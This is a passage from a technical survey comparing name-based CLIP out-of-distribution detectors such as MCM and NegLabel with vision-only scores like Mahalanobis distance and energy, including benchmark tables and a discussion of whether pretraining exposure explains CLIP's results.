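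Generative models are also slow. The run times in *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for multimodal models, correspond to 2.3 to 2.8 seconds per image for GPT-4o and about 0.11 seconds for the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B. NegLabel takes 2.6 milliseconds, so GPT-4o is roughly a thousand times slower, although the tasks and hardware differ.

Several images can share a prompt, so the class list doesn't have to be repeated for each one. Kisel and colleagues found that GPT-4o's accuracy was about the same with ten images per request as with one, while LLaVA-OneVision's fell from 42.6% to 27.2%. But images in the same request can affect each other's labels. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 86.0% when all ten images came from the same class, because it often gave the whole batch one label. An OOD image among similar ID images might therefore be harder to reject.

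Kim and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a small OpenCLIP model that used no negative labels or adaptation to test images, so GPT-4o's advantage doesn't show that generative models beat the best CLIP detectors. No published test seems to compare a generative model with NegLabel, CoEvo or DDE on the same images, or to report AUROC and FPR95 for a prompt with all 1,000 ImageNet names and a "none" option. Even for the 200-class list, results are missing for models released after 2024. A useful first test would run a current generative model and NegLabel on NINCO, where CLIP detectors still accept most OOD images and hand-checked labels make errors easier to interpret.

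## Comparison with vision-only detectors

Name-based and vision-only detectors often differ in more than their use of text. They may use different image encoders, and one may have labelled ID images that the other lacks. If the name-based detector performs better, the reason could be the text or just a better encoder. Running both kinds of score on CLIP's image encoder removes the difference in encoders. A vision-only score on CLIP still benefits from text indirectly, because the encoder was trained on captioned images, but it doesn't compare the image with any words.

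### The same encoder with and without text

These results are for CLIP ViT-B/16 with ImageNet-1k as ID, averaged over the four usual OOD collections:

| Score | Labelled ID images | Class names as text | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, linear probe | Yes | No | 59.89% | 82.04% |
| Energy, linear probe | Yes | No | 35.92% | 92.26% |
| Softmax, fine-tuned | Yes | No | 69.61% | 81.63% |
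| ViM, fine-tuned | Yes | No | 50.20% | 87.82% |
| Nearest neighbour, fine-tuned | Yes | No | 42.19% | 90.97% |
| Energy, fine-tuned | Yes | No | 39.89% | 91.54% |
| MCM | No | Yes | 42.74% | 90.77% |
| NegLabel | No | Yes | 25.40% | 94.21% |

The linear-probe and MCM results come from Ming and colleagues. The others come from *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, where "fine-tuned" means training also changed the last two blocks of the image encoder. The encoder is therefore not identical in every row, but this probably matters little, since the softmax and energy scores perform only slightly worse on the fine-tuned model than on the linear probe.

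MCM's AUROC is almost nine points higher than that of the vision-only probe with softmax confidence, but 1.5 points lower than that of the same probe with energy. Energy also has a lower FPR95 than MCM on each of the four OOD collections. The choice between softmax confidence and energy therefore matters more than the choice between class names and labelled images.

Ming and colleagues state that MCM, which reaches an AUROC of 91.49% with the larger ViT-L/14, outperforms "methods that require training". This is true of most of the trained methods in their table, including MOS (90.11%) and softmax confidence on the same encoder (85.68%). But energy on a linear probe scores higher than MCM, with 93.50% on that encoder and 92.26% on the smaller model. A fairer claim would be that MCM comes close to a good trained detector without using any ID images.

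NegLabel beats every trained score in the table. Its FPR95 is 10.5 points lower than the energy score's on the probe, but nearly half of that gap comes from iNaturalist, where WordNet's plant names are unusually helpful. On Places the two are almost equal, at 35.59% for NegLabel and 36.64% for energy.

### Why Mahalanobis results disagree

The Mahalanobis score often represents vision-only detection in these papers, and it is a poor choice for that role. For an image with features *z*, it is

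$$S_{\text{Maha}}=-\min_k D_k(z),\qquad D_k(z)=(z-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k)$$

where $\mu_k$ is the average of class *k* and Σ is a covariance matrix shared by all classes. The inverse of Σ discounts directions in which ID images of the same class vary a lot.

With CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-1k, Ming and colleagues report an AUROC of 73.14% for this score, whereas *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* reports 61.50%. The second paper also reports an FPR95 of 98.94%, which is worse than the 95% expected from random scoring. It lists the score as zero-shot. The score requires no network training, but it needs labelled ID images to compute the class averages.

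The exact cause of the 12-point gap is uncertain, but the score is known to be sensitive to details such as the length of the feature vectors. Suppose a class average is at (4, 0) and the spread is the same in every direction, so the score ranks images by their ordinary distance from the average. An ID image at (9, 1) points in almost the same direction as the average but is 5.1 away from it. An OOD image at (0, 1) points at a right angle to the average but is only 4.1 away, so the score treats it as more typical of the class. Scaling all three vectors to length one reverses the order, putting the ID image 0.11 away and the OOD image 1.41 away.

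*Mahalanobis++* (2025) scales feature vectors to unit length and finds that this catches OOD images with short feature vectors, which the original score misses. It also finds that scaled features better fit the normal distribution that the score assumes in practice. Ming and colleagues had deliberately left their features unscaled, reasoning that points on a sphere can't follow that distribution.

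Another correction, the relative Mahalanobis score, subtracts $D_0(z)$ from $D_k(z)$, where $D_0(z)$ is the distance from the average of all ID images, computed with their overall covariance. This removes much of the distance unrelated to any particular class. On four benchmarks with a large CLIP model, it raised AUROC by 10.75 points on average.

Using both corrections together can greatly reduce false positives. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek et al., 2026) tested all four versions of the score with the same encoder, labels and difficult OOD images. FPR95 was 93.0% for the original score, 74.8% with scaled features, 70.2% for the relative score and 64.4% with both corrections. A bad result for plain Mahalanobis distance is therefore weak evidence against vision-only detection.

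### Similar classes and bare backgrounds

The same caution applies to the harder tests in the MCM paper. These are the FPR95 values, all with CLIP's image encoder:

| Score | ImageNet-10 as ID, ImageNet-20 as OOD | ImageNet-20 as ID, ImageNet-10 as OOD | Waterbirds as ID, bare backgrounds as OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax after training on ID images | 9.38% | 12.51% | 39.57% |
| Mahalanobis | 78.32% | 43.03% | 2.21% |
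| MCM | 5.00% | 12.91% | 5.87% |

Mahalanobis distance does very badly at separating similar classes, probably because it adds up differences in every direction, including lighting, pose and framing. The difference between a Swiss mountain dog and a wolf can be small compared with that total, so an oddly framed dog may be farther from the class average than a typical wolf. The AUROC is still 85.60%, which suggests that a minority of atypical ID images lowers the threshold.

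The paper's abstract reports that MCM beats "pure visual features" on this task by 13.1 points of AUROC. That figure is MCM's lead over Mahalanobis distance (98.71% against 85.60%). MCM leads the trained softmax score, which also uses no text, by only 0.4 points, so a lack of text doesn't explain Mahalanobis distance's lower score.

Discounting common variation would explain why Mahalanobis distance beats MCM on Waterbirds. The ID images show birds on many different backgrounds, so the covariance matrix gives little weight to the background. But every ID image contains a bird, so the lack of one is unusual and counts for more. Mahalanobis distance may also pick up traces of editing, since the birds in the ID images were cut out of other photographs and pasted in, while the OOD backgrounds are untouched.

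The trained softmax score does worst on this test because the classifier learned to use the background. Most waterbirds in the training set appear over water, so it can confidently classify a picture of empty water as a waterbird. MCM avoids this problem because it is not trained on those images.

### CLIP's image features without names

*Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues, 2023) compared 25 image encoders without using labels or class names. It scored each test image by its highest cosine similarity to any ID training image. CLIP's largest models did best, and on the ImageNet tests they beat encoders trained on ImageNet's labels. Among CLIP models, more accurate encoders were also better detectors, with accuracy explaining at least 92% of the variation in AUROC on each of four benchmarks.

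The same study shows how class names and labels affect detection. The table gives AUROC for CLIP ViT-G, which has 1.8 billion parameters. ImageNet-O contains images that belong to none of the ImageNet-1k classes but that a standard classifier confidently assigns to one of them.

| What the detector uses | CIFAR-100 as ID, CIFAR-10 as OOD | ImageNet-1k as ID, ImageNet-O as OOD | ImageNet-1k as ID, NINCO as OOD |
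|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled ID images (nearest neighbour) | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.0% |
| Class names (the study's version of MCM) | 94.2% | 88.1% | 83.4% |
| Unlabelled ID images and class names | 95.0% | 91.4% | 88.7% |
| Labelled ID images (energy, linear probe) | 96.3% | 92.9% | 90.4% |

With ImageNet-1k as the in-distribution (ID) dataset, detection works about as well with unlabelled images as with class names. Class names work clearly better on the CIFAR test, where many ID and out-of-distribution (OOD) classes are closely related.

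The third row is pseudo-label probing. It gives each unlabelled ID image the class name that CLIP matches best, trains a linear probe on these pseudo-labels and uses the probe's energy score. It comes within two points of a probe trained on the true labels, so for a model this large, text can replace most of the labelling. The method is less reliable with the smaller ViT-B, where it improves on the name-based score on NINCO (75.65% against 72.44%) but does worse on SUN.

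Full fine-tuning is usually not worth the effort on ImageNet. Adaloglou and colleagues report that linear probes beat fine-tuned CLIP models by up to 7.3 AUROC points on average, but they scored the probes with energy and the fine-tuned models with softmax confidence, which may explain much of the difference. A cleaner test used energy for both, on three encoders pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Fine-tuning lowered their AUROC on NINCO from 95.2–95.9% to 88.8–92.9%.

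Before fine-tuning, all three encoders also beat the much larger CLIP ViT-G on NINCO. So the choice of encoder can matter more than using text, though ImageNet-21K's labels may cover some of NINCO's OOD classes.

Text also gives no protection against attacks on the encoder. When OOD images were altered slightly so that their embeddings matched those of ID images, AUROC on the CIFAR test fell to about 50% for both the nearest-neighbour score and the name-based score. The same attack works on both scores because they depend on the same image embedding.

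### Encoders trained only on images

The strongest recent vision-only detectors use encoders trained only on images, such as Meta's DINOv2 and its successor, *DINOv3* (2025). *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports an FPR95 of 28.34% and an AUROC of 92.18% on the usual ImageNet-1k benchmark for a nearest-neighbour score on DINOv2 ViT-B features. The same kind of score on fine-tuned CLIP features had an FPR95 of 42.19%, about 14 points higher. The DINOv2 result is far better than MCM's and a little worse than NegLabel's.

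Class labels may not be necessary either. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies a Mahalanobis score to DINOv3 features without labels or text. Average AUROC over nine pairs of ID and OOD datasets rises from 98.4% with the small encoder to 99.4% with the large one. Most of these pairs are too easy to be informative, but on the hardest one AUROC rises from 86.4% to 97.0%.

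Rozumnyi and colleagues provide the broadest recent comparison. Their new benchmark contains 655 images from ImageNet-1k's own validation set that show none of the 1,000 classes. One example is a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, that ImageNet labelled "electric ray". Because these images went through the same collection process as the in-distribution images, a detector can't reject them just for looking like another dataset. More than half of the 655 images show a close relative of the class ImageNet assigned.

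Without negative labels, image-text models do worse than vision-only detectors on this benchmark. The best vision-only detector, a linear probe on the largest DINOv3 model, has an FPR95 of 64.4%, compared with 71.8% for the best of eight image-text models and 87.0% for CLIP ViT-B/16. The researchers picked the best of 21 scores for each vision model and the best of seven for each image-text model, which slightly favours the vision models. The encoders also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of text.

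Negative labels reverse the order. The researchers asked GPT-5.4 for 20 close relatives of each ID class and used the answers in NegLabel's formula. With SigLIP2, this lowered FPR95 to 51.3%, well beyond the sampling error of at most four points. Their supplementary results show how far this depends on the test. Each FPR95 value below is an average over eight models, and the first column uses the best of the 21 scores for each model and dataset:

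| OOD images | Trained vision models | WordNet labels | GPT-5.4 labels | Both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 5.0% | 1.2% | 40.4% | 5.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 12.8% | 29.6% | 55.9% | 35.3% |
| Textures | 24.9% | 66.4% | 72.4% | 67.9% |
| NINCO | 27.9% | 44.9% | 50.4% | 40.7% |
| SSB-hard | 49.0% | 62.3% | 61.8% | 57.6% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 69.7% | 74.6% | 58.6% | 58.8% |

Name-based detectors make fewer errors than the trained vision models when their list names what the images show. This is the case for dictionary words on plants and for close relatives of the ID classes on Fi-ImageNet-1k. In the rest of the table, the trained vision models make far fewer errors. GPT-5.4 may also have a small advantage on the new benchmark, because the annotators who selected the images saw its descriptions of them and kept only images that they could name.

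Choosing the right negative labels would help much more than any change of encoder has so far. SigLIP2's FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k drops to 6.0% when the negative labels are the true names of the OOD classes.

### Image domains that CLIP handles badly

All the ImageNet tests use the kind of photograph that CLIP handles well. Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025), in *COOkeD*, also tried satellite images and close-ups of textures as ID data, with some classes of each held out as near-OOD. They compared a ResNet-18 trained on the ID images, a linear probe on CLIP ViT-B/16, zero-shot CLIP, and an ensemble of all three. Each cell gives the near-OOD AUROC followed by the far-OOD AUROC:

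| ID images | ResNet-18 | CLIP probe | Zero-shot CLIP | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 83.16% / 81.25% | 79.90% / 93.30% | 73.99% / 82.19% | 84.32% / 93.75% |
| Satellite images | 94.91% / 99.78% | 96.32% / 99.94% | 72.50% / 90.56% | 94.30% / 100.0% |
| Textures | 71.53% / 86.66% | 80.74% / 96.40% | 59.63% / 85.96% | 77.70% / 97.33% |
| ImageNet-1k | 77.66% / 87.06% | 76.92% / 89.07% | 75.06% / 88.54% | 82.22% / 93.01% |
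| ImageNet-1k with altered images | 63.91% / 76.25% | 60.40% / 74.91% | 66.17% / 81.90% | 68.12% / 83.79% |

The researchers conclude that CLIP is generally stronger on far-OOD images, but that an ordinary trained classifier can do better on near-OOD ones. On near-OOD images, ResNet-18 beats zero-shot CLIP in the first four rows, but the CLIP probe beats ResNet-18 on satellite images and textures. On far-OOD images, CLIP's advantage comes mostly from the probe, since zero-shot CLIP is only slightly ahead of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1k and is well behind it on satellite images.

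Zero-shot CLIP performs poorly on near-OOD satellite and texture images because it can't classify the ID images well. Its accuracy on the satellite classes is 70.12%, compared with 99.78% for ResNet-18. Negative labels don't solve this problem. In a separate comparison on the same textures, NegLabel's near-OOD AUROC was 55.03%, which is not far above chance and lower than MCM's 61.84%.

The last row shows the opposite weakness, with both trained classifiers doing worse than zero-shot CLIP. They learned only from ordinary photographs, but the ID images here include corrupted, stylised and unusually difficult pictures of ImageNet classes.

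The ensemble averages the three sets of class probabilities. If three classifiers are each 90% sure that a tractor is a dog, but each picks a different breed, no breed gets much more than a third of the averaged probability, which marks the image as unfamiliar. In the main method, the score is the negative entropy of the averaged probabilities, which is low when the probability is spread over many classes. The table uses the highest averaged probability instead. The ensemble has the best result in most cells, but not for near-OOD satellite and texture images. There, the poor zero-shot member lowers its result, and the CLIP probe alone does better.

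On ImageNet-1k, some detectors built on a single ordinary classifier do better still. SCALE rescales a trained network's internal activations before computing energy. With a ResNet-50, it has an AUROC of 81.36% on near-OOD images and 96.53% on far-OOD images, compared with 73.15% and 94.65% for NegLabel with CLIP ViT-B/16. CombOOD has a higher average than SCALE, but Humblot-Renaux and colleagues took CombOOD's results from a public leaderboard and had trouble running it themselves.

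SCALE doesn't perform well on every network. On Fi-ImageNet-1k with SwinV2, a more modern vision model, its FPR95 is 93.7%, compared with 73.3% for the best-performing score. Users of trained detectors therefore have to choose a score that suits the encoder.

### Which detector to choose

A user who has only a list of class names has to use a name-based detector, and a user whose list changes often will probably prefer one. Labelled photographs would add little when the list is narrow and the images are far-OOD. The softmax score had an AUROC of 99.5% after fine-tuning on Food-101, against 99.4% for MCM. A name-based detector is also a good choice when the unfamiliar objects are likely to be close relatives of the ID classes and a language model can list those relatives, as on Fi-ImageNet-1k.

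For a fixed list of classes with plenty of labelled images, a linear probe on a strong vision encoder is the better default. Training one on ImageNet takes less than 15 minutes on a single graphics card once the features are stored. Energy and the relative Mahalanobis score with scaled features are reasonable scores to try first. The user can hold back some labelled images to set the threshold. In specialised fields such as satellite imagery, labelled images are close to essential for detecting near-OOD classes.

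A few labelled images aren't necessarily better than class names. With ten photographs per class, a probe on CLIP ViT-G had an AUROC of 83.0% on NINCO, about the same as the 83.4% from names alone. Users with only a few labelled images, or with many unlabelled ones, should use the names as well. An ensemble is worth the extra computation when the ID images may change in style or quality after training, because its zero-shot member doesn't depend on how the training photographs looked.

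## Whether web-scale pretraining explains the advantage

CLIP's 400 million training pairs probably include captioned photographs of most of the classes that the standard benchmarks treat as unfamiliar. A CLIP-based detector may therefore reject a tractor because tractors were in the training data, and it might do much worse on objects that weren't. Li and colleagues call this problem information leakage and argue that it can inflate test results. They are especially concerned about detectors with "no" or "not" prompts, which may be identifying classes from CLIP's training data instead of inferring that something is unfamiliar.

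The usual reply is that the user's class list determines what is OOD. Esmaeilpour and colleagues define zero-shot detection by the names of the listed classes alone, and Miyai and colleagues rule out the use of ID images but place no limit on what pretraining contained. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) likewise counts an image as OOD if it contains no object from an ID class. Under these definitions, a model may legitimately use its ability to recognise tractors to reject a tractor image when the listed classes are pet breeds.

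The reply settles which answer is correct, but not how well a detector will do on objects that its pretraining data lacked. How much the objection matters therefore depends on the claim:

- NegLabel accepts about a quarter of the OOD images in the usual ImageNet-1k test. This is true on either view, and it is a reasonable guide for users whose unfamiliar images show common things.
- CLIP-based detectors can flag objects unlike anything in their training data. The usual benchmarks don't support this claim on either view, because they don't check what CLIP's training data contained.
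- Class names make detection better than images alone. Testing this requires a vision-only model with similar exposure. A classifier trained only on ImageNet-1k has seen far fewer kinds of object than CLIP, so beating it proves little about text.

### What exposure would predict

If exposure matters, detection should get worse for classes that are rare or absent in the pretraining data, for images from specialised fields, and for models trained on data filtered to remove the test classes. The size of the effect should also depend on which score is used.

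MCM uses only the names of the ID classes. If CLIP's pretraining data contained few examples of an ID class, images of that class may match its name poorly and get low scores. Exposure to the OOD classes during pretraining can affect MCM only indirectly, by changing how the image encoder embeds their images. NegLabel depends more directly on this exposure, because a negative label has to match the OOD image.

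In the earlier invented example, an unfamiliar image has similarities of 0.24 and 0.22 to two class names and 0.27, 0.20 and 0.19 to three negative labels. NegLabel gives it a score of 0.053. If the pretraining data had contained almost no such objects, so that the best negative label reached only 0.21 and the other similarities stayed the same, the NegLabel score would rise to 0.94. The detector would then probably accept the image, though its MCM score wouldn't change.

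### Rare concepts are harder to classify

The best evidence that exposure matters comes from studies of classification. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts appear in public pretraining collections. They counted an image-text pair only if the caption contained the concept and an image-tagging model also found it in the picture. Across CLIP models trained on collections of 3 million to 400 million pairs, accuracy on a concept rose in a straight line with the logarithm of its frequency *f*:

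$$\text{accuracy}\approx a+b\log_{10} f$$

So going from 100 to 1,000 examples helps about as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000. The pattern remained after the researchers took a collection of 200 million pairs and removed the 50 million most similar to the test images, so near-copies of those images can't fully explain it.

They also built a test called "Let It Wag!" from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. The accuracy of 40 CLIP models on it was up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet, though the gap was smaller for the more capable models. Rarity may not be the only reason for the gap, since a wormsnake is also hard to tell from other snakes.

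These results make it plausible that exposure affects detection, but they don't measure the effect. To classify a picture of a wormsnake correctly, a classifier has to score "wormsnake" above every other name. NegLabel could reject the same picture by matching it to "snake" or "reptile", provided that no snakes are on the user's list. Detection may therefore need less exposure to the exact class than classification does, except when the ID and OOD classes are close in meaning.

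### Removing images that resemble the test

The pretraining data may also contain the test images or very similar ones. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) compared a small subset of CLIP's training data with several test sets and concluded that overlap helps CLIP's accuracy on natural changes in the images. This kind of comparison can't show how well the model would have done without the overlap.

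Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, retrained CLIP to find out. They started with about 200 million image-text pairs from LAION and added ImageNet's training photographs. For each test image, they found the most similar ImageNet training photograph and removed every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that photograph was, so the remaining LAION data were no more similar to the test set than ImageNet's training data.

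Removing the 8.3 million training pairs that closely matched ImageNet-Sketch images lowered CLIP's accuracy on that test set from 50.21% to 44.78%. The researchers estimate that a model trained only on ImageNet that matched CLIP's accuracy on ordinary photographs would get roughly 14% on the sketches. Close matches in the training data therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage. Removing close matches for six test sets at once lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs only from 68.66% to 68.05%.

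The correlation alone would have suggested a larger effect. Before any images were removed, CLIP correctly classified about 35% of the sketches that had no similar training image and up to 69% of those with duplicates. Perhaps sketches with many close matches also tend to be clearer or show more common objects.

The experiment has two limits as evidence about detection. Mayilvahanan and colleagues call the sketches OOD because of their style, but the sketches show ImageNet-1k classes, so a detector should accept them. Even with the closest sketches of dogs removed from their training data, the retrained models had still seen photographs of dogs and sketches of other animals. The study shows that CLIP doesn't depend mainly on near-copies, but it doesn't show that CLIP can recognize a class absent from its training data.

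### Detection across many CLIP models

Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2023) measured detection directly in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* by running MCM on 51 zero-shot CLIP models. They later extended the comparison to 84 models in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*. In both studies, the correlation with ID accuracy described earlier held among models trained on data from the same source. At equal accuracy, models trained on OpenAI's data were better at detection than models trained on LAION on three of the OOD sets.

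Exposure to the OOD classes during pretraining could explain the difference between the two data sources. OpenAI's limit on the number of pairs per search query may have given less common things a larger share of its data. But the sources also differ in other ways, such as caption quality, and the study didn't count how often the OOD classes appear in either one. The correlation between classification accuracy and OOD detection is also hard to interpret, because a better encoder would improve both whether or not it had seen the OOD classes.

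The same work compares models trained on filtered and unfiltered data. Accuracy is the average over seven ImageNet-style test sets, and FPR95 is the average over six OOD sets:

| Training data | Filtered | Accuracy, ViT-B/16 | FPR95, ViT-B/16 | Accuracy, ViT-L/14 | FPR95, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | No | 61% | 65% | 68% | 59% |
| MetaCLIP-400M | Yes | 67% | 62% | 76% | 50% |
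| LAION-2B | No | 64% | 64% | 72% | 52% |
| DFN-2B | Yes | 70% | 52% | 78% | 39% |

Increasing the pretraining data from 400 million to two billion LAION pairs barely changes FPR95 for the smaller encoder, though it helps the larger one. This is only weak evidence against the idea that exposure during pretraining explains the advantage. If detection followed the same logarithmic pattern as classification, five times as many examples of each class would bring only 70% of the gain from ten times as many.

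Filtering lowers FPR95 for both encoders, but this is weak evidence against the exposure explanation because the filters select for quality or balance the data and weren't designed to remove the OOD classes. A more informative comparison uses CommonPool, where the filtered data are a subset of the unfiltered data. Filtering can't have added examples of any OOD class there, yet FPR95 fell from 86% to 81% with ViT-B/16. The number of examples therefore isn't the only factor, although the filter may have increased the share of useful ones. On a larger pool with ViT-L/14, FPR95 stayed at 54%.

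Tu and colleagues found that CLIP models detect OOD images better if they are fine-tuned on ImageNet-12K before ImageNet-1k, even without a notable gain in accuracy. ImageNet-12K covers thousands of classes that aren't in ImageNet-1k, so the improvement could come from exposure to those classes or from learning finer distinctions in general.

### OOD classes inside and outside ImageNet-21K

Bitterwolf and colleagues come closest to testing these explanations. They split the 64 OOD classes of NINCO, their hand-checked dataset, by whether each belongs to a class in ImageNet-21K. They then compared vision models with and without pretraining on ImageNet-21K. If the models benefit from having seen the OOD classes, pretraining should help more with the classes that ImageNet-21K covers.

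Seven architectures appear in both forms. Averaging their results gives these reductions in FPR95, in percentage points:

| Score | OOD classes in ImageNet-21K | Other OOD classes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 13.9 | 7.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 13.5 | 21.2 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 13.3 | 13.9 |

The results for maximum softmax probability fit the exposure explanation, those for Mahalanobis distance contradict it, and those for relative Mahalanobis distance show almost no difference. Bitterwolf and colleagues also conclude that pretraining doesn't change the pattern substantially. They advise caution because one group has only nine classes and the other has 55, and because the groups differ in difficulty. Comparing the same classes before and after pretraining partly corrects for the difference in difficulty, but nine classes are still too few for a precise answer.

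In their results with the relative Mahalanobis score, the ImageNet-12K step lowered the FPR95 of two fine-tuned CLIP models by 10 to 15 points on classes outside ImageNet-21K, but by only 2 to 4 points on classes inside it. ImageNet-12K is a subset of ImageNet-21K, so direct exposure to the test classes should have helped more on the classes inside. With maximum softmax probability, however, one model improved about equally on both groups and the other improved more on the classes inside ImageNet-21K.

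Zero-shot CLIP with MCM did worse on the classes that ImageNet-21K covers. With the smaller of two CLIP models, FPR95 was 82.6% on those classes and 62.8% on the others. With the larger, it was 68.9% and 55.8%. This doesn't show that exposure hurts CLIP, because whether a class is in ImageNet-21K is a poor guide to how often it appears in web captions. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* cites the result as evidence that overlap with CLIP's pretraining data is unlikely to matter, but the same limitation makes that evidence weaker than the paper suggests.

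One NINCO class shows that exposure to an OOD class during pretraining isn't always enough to detect it. ImageNet-21K includes fur seals, and a classifier trained on it labels 92% of the Galápagos fur seal images as "fur seal". But when Bitterwolf and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-21K-pretrained vision transformer on ImageNet-1k and applied the Mahalanobis score, the detector accepted 98% of the same images, mostly because they resemble the ID class "sea lion". Pretraining can teach a model to distinguish the two animals, but this detector didn't use that distinction. A detector with "fur seal" among its negative labels might use it.

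### Vision-only models have seen unfamiliar classes too

Vision-only encoders can also see a wide range of images in pretraining. ImageNet-21K includes labelled pictures of many classes outside ImageNet-1k, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from very large collections of images without captions. Strong detectors built on these encoders may benefit from familiar pictures just as CLIP does. Web-scale exposure alone therefore can't explain an advantage for CLIP over these detectors, and on many of the ImageNet tests CLIP has no such advantage.

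More pretraining data doesn't guarantee better detection either. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested an EfficientNet-B7 classifier with and without extra training on JFT-300M, Google's collection of 300 million images. The extra data raised accuracy from 84.9% to 86.8%, but with the relative Mahalanobis score, FPR95 on the classes outside ImageNet-21K rose from 50.4% to 72.0%. The training method may explain the increase, because an ImageNet classifier labeled the extra images and could have given ID labels to unfamiliar objects.

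CLIP's pretraining also exposes it to names. This fits the comparison with vision-only detectors, where name-based detectors did best when their negative labels described the test images. It also fits NegLabel's success on iNaturalist, for which WordNet supplies many plant names. A negative label can help only if pretraining has linked the word to the right kind of picture, so these detectors rely on some exposure.

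### Specialised images test two things at once

Li and colleagues propose replacing the usual benchmarks with specialised images, such as pathology slides and satellite photographs. Results so far suggest that such images are harder, since Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP was very poor at near-OOD detection on satellite and texture images.

Such tests are useful to people who work with these images, but they can't show whether exposure to the OOD classes explains CLIP's advantage. CLIP is probably also less familiar with the ID classes, and a detector that matches ID images poorly to their own names will fail whatever the OOD images show. CLIP's low accuracy on the satellite ID classes suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the ID classes. Using pathology slides as OOD images for a list of pet breeds would keep the ID classes familiar, but a slide looks so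 unlike a pet that the test would be too easy.

Recent products could make a better test. With older car models as the ID classes, one group of OOD images could show models launched after OpenAI collected CLIP's data, and another could show older models outside the ID classes. The researcher would match the two groups for how closely they resemble the ID cars. If the detector mistook more of the new models for ID, exposure to the older models during pretraining would be a likely reason. The test requires no retraining, but new cars often look like their predecessors and share their names.

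### The missing experiment

The most direct test would remove chosen OOD classes from the pretraining data, retrain CLIP and measure detection. No published example of this experiment is easy to find. A good design would use two groups of OOD classes, A and B, with about the same number of training pairs. One model would train without A and the other without B, while both kept all the ID classes. If $F_{-A}(B)$ is the FPR95 on group B of the model trained without A, and the other terms follow the same pattern, the average effect of exposure is

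$$\frac{\bigl[F_{-A}(A)-F_{-B}(A)\bigr]+\bigl[F_{-B}(B)-F_{-A}(B)\bigr]}{2}$$

Each bracket compares two models on the same images, so differences in difficulty between the groups cancel. For example, if exposure lowers FPR95 from 50% to 40% on group A and from 35% to 31% on group B, the average effect is 7 points. Running both MCM and NegLabel would also test the prediction that exposure to the OOD classes matters more for NegLabel.

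A university group could afford the training, since Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained each of their ViT-B/32 models in several days on one machine with eight graphics cards. Removing the classes completely is harder. Deleting every caption that contains "tractor" would leave pictures of tractors with other captions, and Udandarao and colleagues found that the image and caption share no concept in between 5% and 36% of the pairs in the collections they checked. An image tagger would catch many of the remaining tractor pictures but not all. The researcher would also have to decide whether to remove close relatives such as harvesters, because a detector could still reject a tractor by matching it to "harvester".
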